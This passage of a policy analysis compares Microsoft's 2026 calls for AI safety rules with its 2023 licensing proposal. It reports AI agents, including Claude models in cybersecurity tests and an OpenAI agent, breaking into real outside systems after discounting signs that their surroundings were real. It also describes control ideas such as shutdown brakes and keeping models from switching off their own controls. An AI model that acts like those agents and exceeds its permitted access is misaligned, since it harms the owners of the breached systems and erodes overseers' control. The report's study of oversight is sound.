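Meanwhile, developers were disclosing that their AI agents had broken into other people's systems. Between July and September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models did so during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar break-ins by models from Meta and Google.

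An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Delays like this are the background to one of Smith's October proposals.

### Smith's July interview

Smith spoke to Nolan at the AI for Good Global Summit, in an interview *Fortune* published on 9 July. He said officials had information about an urgent cybersecurity risk and were right to act against Fable, but found that an export control was the only regulatory tool they could use. He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

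Nolan also reports Smith as saying that frontier models need to be assessed before release. Her paraphrase does not specify who should assess them or whether a bad result should stop a launch. By itself, it could describe the voluntary tests that Microsoft had agreed with CAISI in May. But Smith also complained that the government lacked the tools it needed, and a voluntary test would not have helped with a developer that had refused to withdraw its model. He seems to have wanted the government to have the legal power to stop a release, which is more than he is known to have asked of it since 2023.

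Smith did not describe this power in any detail. He said common sense meant "don't be heavy-handed, but have enough of a touch" to do what was necessary. The events of June probably changed his mind, or at least what he was willing to say, since his answer to Cruz in May 2025 had warned against preapproval requirements without making an exception for light ones. He may instead have held the same view all along, because Cruz had asked about a "heavy handed" process.

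Microsoft also had a commercial reason to want clear rules. After Anthropic withdrew its models, a British lawmaker said that hospitals and researchers had lost access to crucial technology overnight, and Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called the episode a lesson in relying on too few providers. Smith told Nolan that people abroad would not buy American services unless they were confident of "certainty of supply". A predictable check before release would help, because a model that had passed would be less likely to disappear from Azure a few weeks later. Smith's safety and commercial arguments therefore support the same policy, and the interview does not show which mattered more to him.

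### What he asked for in October

Smith was more specific in the BBC interview released on 11 October, from which Constantin describes three measures. AI systems that control autonomous devices or critical infrastructure would need a "safety brake or emergency brake", both at the company running the model and in the cloud infrastructure beneath it. Companies would be legally required to write incident reports and to tell the victims if their agents broke into someone's systems, as companies already do after a data breach. The third, which Smith called the biggest and most important, concerned government sign-off.

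Accounts of the interview differ on whether Smith demanded government sign-off before release. The summary above Constantin's article lists sign-off among the things he wants, but the article itself is more cautious and raises only the question of whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models before release. *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules* (Sunil, 2026) reports the brake, the notices to victims and the incident reports, but not sign-off. The summary of *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) mentions only brakes and incident reports. If Smith had plainly demanded that governments be able to veto his partners' products, at least one of these articles would probably have led with it.

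Smith was clearly arguing for sign-off before release, though. He pointed out that milk cartons and passenger aircraft already go through inspection and certification, and said, "We know how to do this for other products." He had earlier used the aircraft comparison with Ossoff to explain how a regulator might certify a future GPT model. The published accounts show at most that Smith favoured sign-off without committing Microsoft to a particular rule. He was much firmer in 2023, when he told Blumenthal that a developer of an advanced model "needs" a licence before going ahead.

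Smith had also compared AI with milk before. In February 2024, he asked in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024) whether the most powerful technology in the world shouldn't have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. He evidently kept making the general case for regulation after he stopped asking Congress for licensing. That supports the reading that Microsoft's position stayed constant a little, but the comparison commits the company to very little, because food safety law includes inspections, labels, recalls and fines. Anyone from a supporter of licensing to a supporter of better labels could use it.

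Two days after the BBC interview came out, Smith told reporters in Dublin that companies had to "step up and do more" and that the public needed confidence in safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle. He wanted those standards to be "real and effective", the same two adjectives he had used before the Senate in 2023 to describe oversight by an independent agency. Standards can exist without an agency to enforce them, but the Irish Times' *AI's impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026) reported his view at the summit that industry must be regulated to keep people safe, so he was not proposing that companies simply write their own.

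Eight months earlier, Smith had said in India that AI companies know the right thing to do regardless of the law. The contrast with his October position is smaller than it looks, because his examples in India were child safety and the future of work, not dangerous capabilities or rogue agents (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). Someone could trust companies to handle the first two issues and still want laws to address the others. Even so, child safety is an odd issue to leave to companies' goodwill, and Hawley had pressed him on it in 2023.

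### Why Britain should lead

Smith wanted Britain to lead on global rules partly because of its AI Security Institute, which he said had the best technical ability in the world to test AI models. *UK best placed to lead on global AI safety rules* (Coates, 2026) also reports that he cited the institute's work as evidence of British expertise. His other reason was political. He told the BBC that people in Washington do not look at London the way they look at Brussels. The US administration might therefore consider a British proposal when it would dismiss the same idea from the EU.

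Smith's praise for the institute's skill is consistent with Microsoft's doubts about testing in 2024, when the company told NIST that the science was weak. If sign-off depends on test results, the evaluators have to be good. But the institute sees models before release only under voluntary agreements with their developers, which do not let it block a launch. Britain would have to pass a law to do what he described, and that law would govern releases in Britain. American developers would be free to launch at home unless the United States adopted the rule or agreed to recognise British decisions.

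Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons, introduces Rishi Sunak, whose government launched the institute in 2023, as an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. This is poor evidence that the connection shaped Smith's advice, since he was already urging Britain to lead in 2023, when Sunak was prime minister. City AM's *‘Get the companies under control!’* recounts a speech at Chatham House, a London policy institute, in which Smith called for national and international licensing and said that Britain could offer a "new paradigm" for AI safety at its coming summit. He turned to Britain again in October 2026, with a less definite request.

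### What Microsoft would ask of itself

Nadella also wrote about safety that month, focusing on how to control models rather than on law. In a post on X that Sunil quotes, he argued that people must assume a model is compromised and "contain it from the start". He said that any authorised person should be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and that companies should separate a model from the mechanisms that govern its actions so that the model cannot switch off its own controls. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026) adds that he compared an advanced model to a powerful employee who might make a mistake or work for someone else.

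For example, an agent reorganising a company's files under Nadella's design could request the deletion of a folder, but separate software would check its permissions and carry out the deletion. If the agent started copying passwords, a manager could stop it through that software, regardless of how the model had interpreted its instructions. The brake Microsoft wanted in 2023 was only for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, while this one would also cover office assistants.

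Nadella said in a post that the industry needed to "standardize on" better containment technologies as models advance. Sunil thought Nadella was pushing back against Trump's call for AI companies to regulate themselves. That may be right, but an industry body could set such a standard and keep it voluntary. As Sunil reports the post, Nadella did not ask for a law or a regulator.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, covers the behaviour of the company's own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Anthropic's models had done roughly the opposite in the test incidents, recklessly pursuing their tasks on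 real systems.

The code is an attempt to train models to stop when told to, while Nadella's brake is for a model whose training did not work. Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training when it was published, and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. The code sets a standard for models but gives nobody outside Microsoft the power to block the release of a model that breaks it.

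Suleyman went a little further that month, telling Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief* that it was time for the top laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Outsiders could then compare the laboratories and warn of a dangerous jump in ability. But the laboratories would have to agree to disclose, so the proposal is closer to the voluntary commitments of July 2023 than to the licence Microsoft requested alongside them.

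### The 2026 proposals and the 2023 elements

| 2023 element | What Microsoft's executives proposed between July and October 2026 |
|---|---|
| New regulator | No new US agency; better tools for the government, with Britain leading on global rules |
| Threshold | None; Smith refers to "frontier" models |
| Notice of training runs | No request |
| Risk assessments | Assessment of frontier models before release |
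| Internal and external testing | Government evaluators; disclosure of capabilities to third parties |
| Licence for models | Government sign-off before release, raised as the most important question |
| Licensed data centres with customer checks | No licence or customer checks |
| Monitoring and information sharing | A legal duty to report incidents and notify victims |
| Safety brakes for infrastructure | Brakes at the company running the model and in its cloud; Nadella would extend them to any model |

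In 2026 Microsoft again proposed the safety brake, almost unchanged and with the same two layers as in 2023. Smith had left it out of his written testimony in May 2025.

The duty to notify victims is new. Microsoft's 2023 plan said little about the owner of a computer that an AI agent had broken into. It was written when people worried more about others misusing models than about what an agent might do by itself. The duty also departs somewhat from the position of Microsoft's trade association, BSA, which had asked California to delete SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Smith named no deadline, so the two positions may still be compatible, but he was publicly asking for a kind of duty that BSA had resisted.

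It makes Microsoft's silence on SB 53, which already requires incident reports to the state, harder to explain too.

The 2026 call for checks before release leaves out the 2023 plan's advance notice and licensed data centres, which would have covered testing. A regulator that first sees a model when it is ready for release cannot prevent an accident during testing, which is when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems.

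Sign-off also poses a practical problem without an American regulator, because CAISI could run the tests but has no power to refuse a release. Smith may have avoided the subject of a regulator because the White House had rejected a new AI regulator in March 2026. He may also have meant that an existing body such as CAISI should get the power.

### The White House accord and three bills

On 29 September 2026, technology companies signed voluntary safety commitments with Trump, called the White House accord. Sunil describes the accord as having no legal force or penalties and leaving companies to set up and enforce their own security controls. Constantin reports that Smith told the BBC such pledges were a good step but no longer enough. In 2023, Microsoft had likewise endorsed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments while asking for a law.

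Microsoft probably did not sign the accord. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to carry it out by forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft's absence from the list does not prove that it did not sign, since a company could have signed in September without accepting the later deadlines. The absence is more surprising because the list includes Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, so the government apparently did not choose only companies with the most capable models.

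By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what a developer must do first.

The FRONTIER Act is the lightest of them. Knapp (2026), who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, wrote in August in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that the act covered transparency in model development, oversight and incident reporting. The revised version, by Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill overlaps with Smith's October request on incident reports, and its power to block a model would address his complaint that the government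 had only export controls to use.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about a dangerous model well before release. Advance notice had the same purpose in Microsoft's 2023 proposal. Microsoft never proposed two of the draft's other provisions, which would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

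The MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, comes closest to what Microsoft asked for in 2023. It would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Such approval and a new regulator were the central parts of Microsoft's licensing proposal, and the requirement matches Smith's description of an agency certifying a model before its developer could sell it. The SAFE AI Act is stricter in several ways but resembles the 2023 proposal less closely.

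Microsoft has no known position on any of these bills, though it does comment on other legislation. *Responsible AI*, an index of the company's posts, includes one by Smith from 31 August titled "House passes historic reforms to rein in secret surveillance". The index runs to late October but has no title about the FRONTIER Act, which was then before Congress. Smith had called for legal duties in his interviews, so an endorsement would have been a natural next step.

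He may have hesitated because of preemption. According to Transformer, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas Humphries had said in 2025 that Microsoft wanted federal law to displace state rules on frontier safety. Knapp argued that Congress should not let this dispute block a federal framework. He thought fears of a patchwork of state laws were largely unfounded, because California and other states were in effect setting a national standard, and he noted that more than 250 state legislators had opposed federal attempts to override their laws. If Microsoft withheld support from the MONITOR Act only because the bill left state law alone, the company would be putting preemption ahead of the federal approval it had once called indispensable.

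### Does the timing suit Microsoft?

The suspicion that Microsoft is building a moat, which The Business Index revived in October, has more support than it did in 2023. The government had just held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The publicised break-ins involved those two companies, Google and Meta. Microsoft's models were slightly behind the best, so a rule that delayed the leaders would give it time to catch up. The company released seven new models five weeks after Smith's BBC interview. Nadella's advice to treat every model as compromised could also help Microsoft's cloud business sell the controls that companies would then need.

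However, Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and loses some of that money when they cannot launch. Sunil reports that Altman was arguing for light regulation at the time because he thought AI's benefits justified accepting some risks. Smith was therefore asking for stricter treatment of OpenAI, Microsoft's main partner, than Altman wanted. The brake Smith proposed would also impose a duty on cloud operators, including Microsoft.

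The many accidents in 2026 are also a simpler explanation for the timing of Microsoft's renewed call, since people usually call for safety rules after accidents. Microsoft had already asked for licensing in 2023, when its closest partner, OpenAI, was in the lead and did not need time to catch up.

Much depends on the threshold, which Smith did not specify. A sign-off rule that used California's threshold might exempt MAI-Base-2, but under the EU's lower threshold Microsoft would probably have to wait for approval too.
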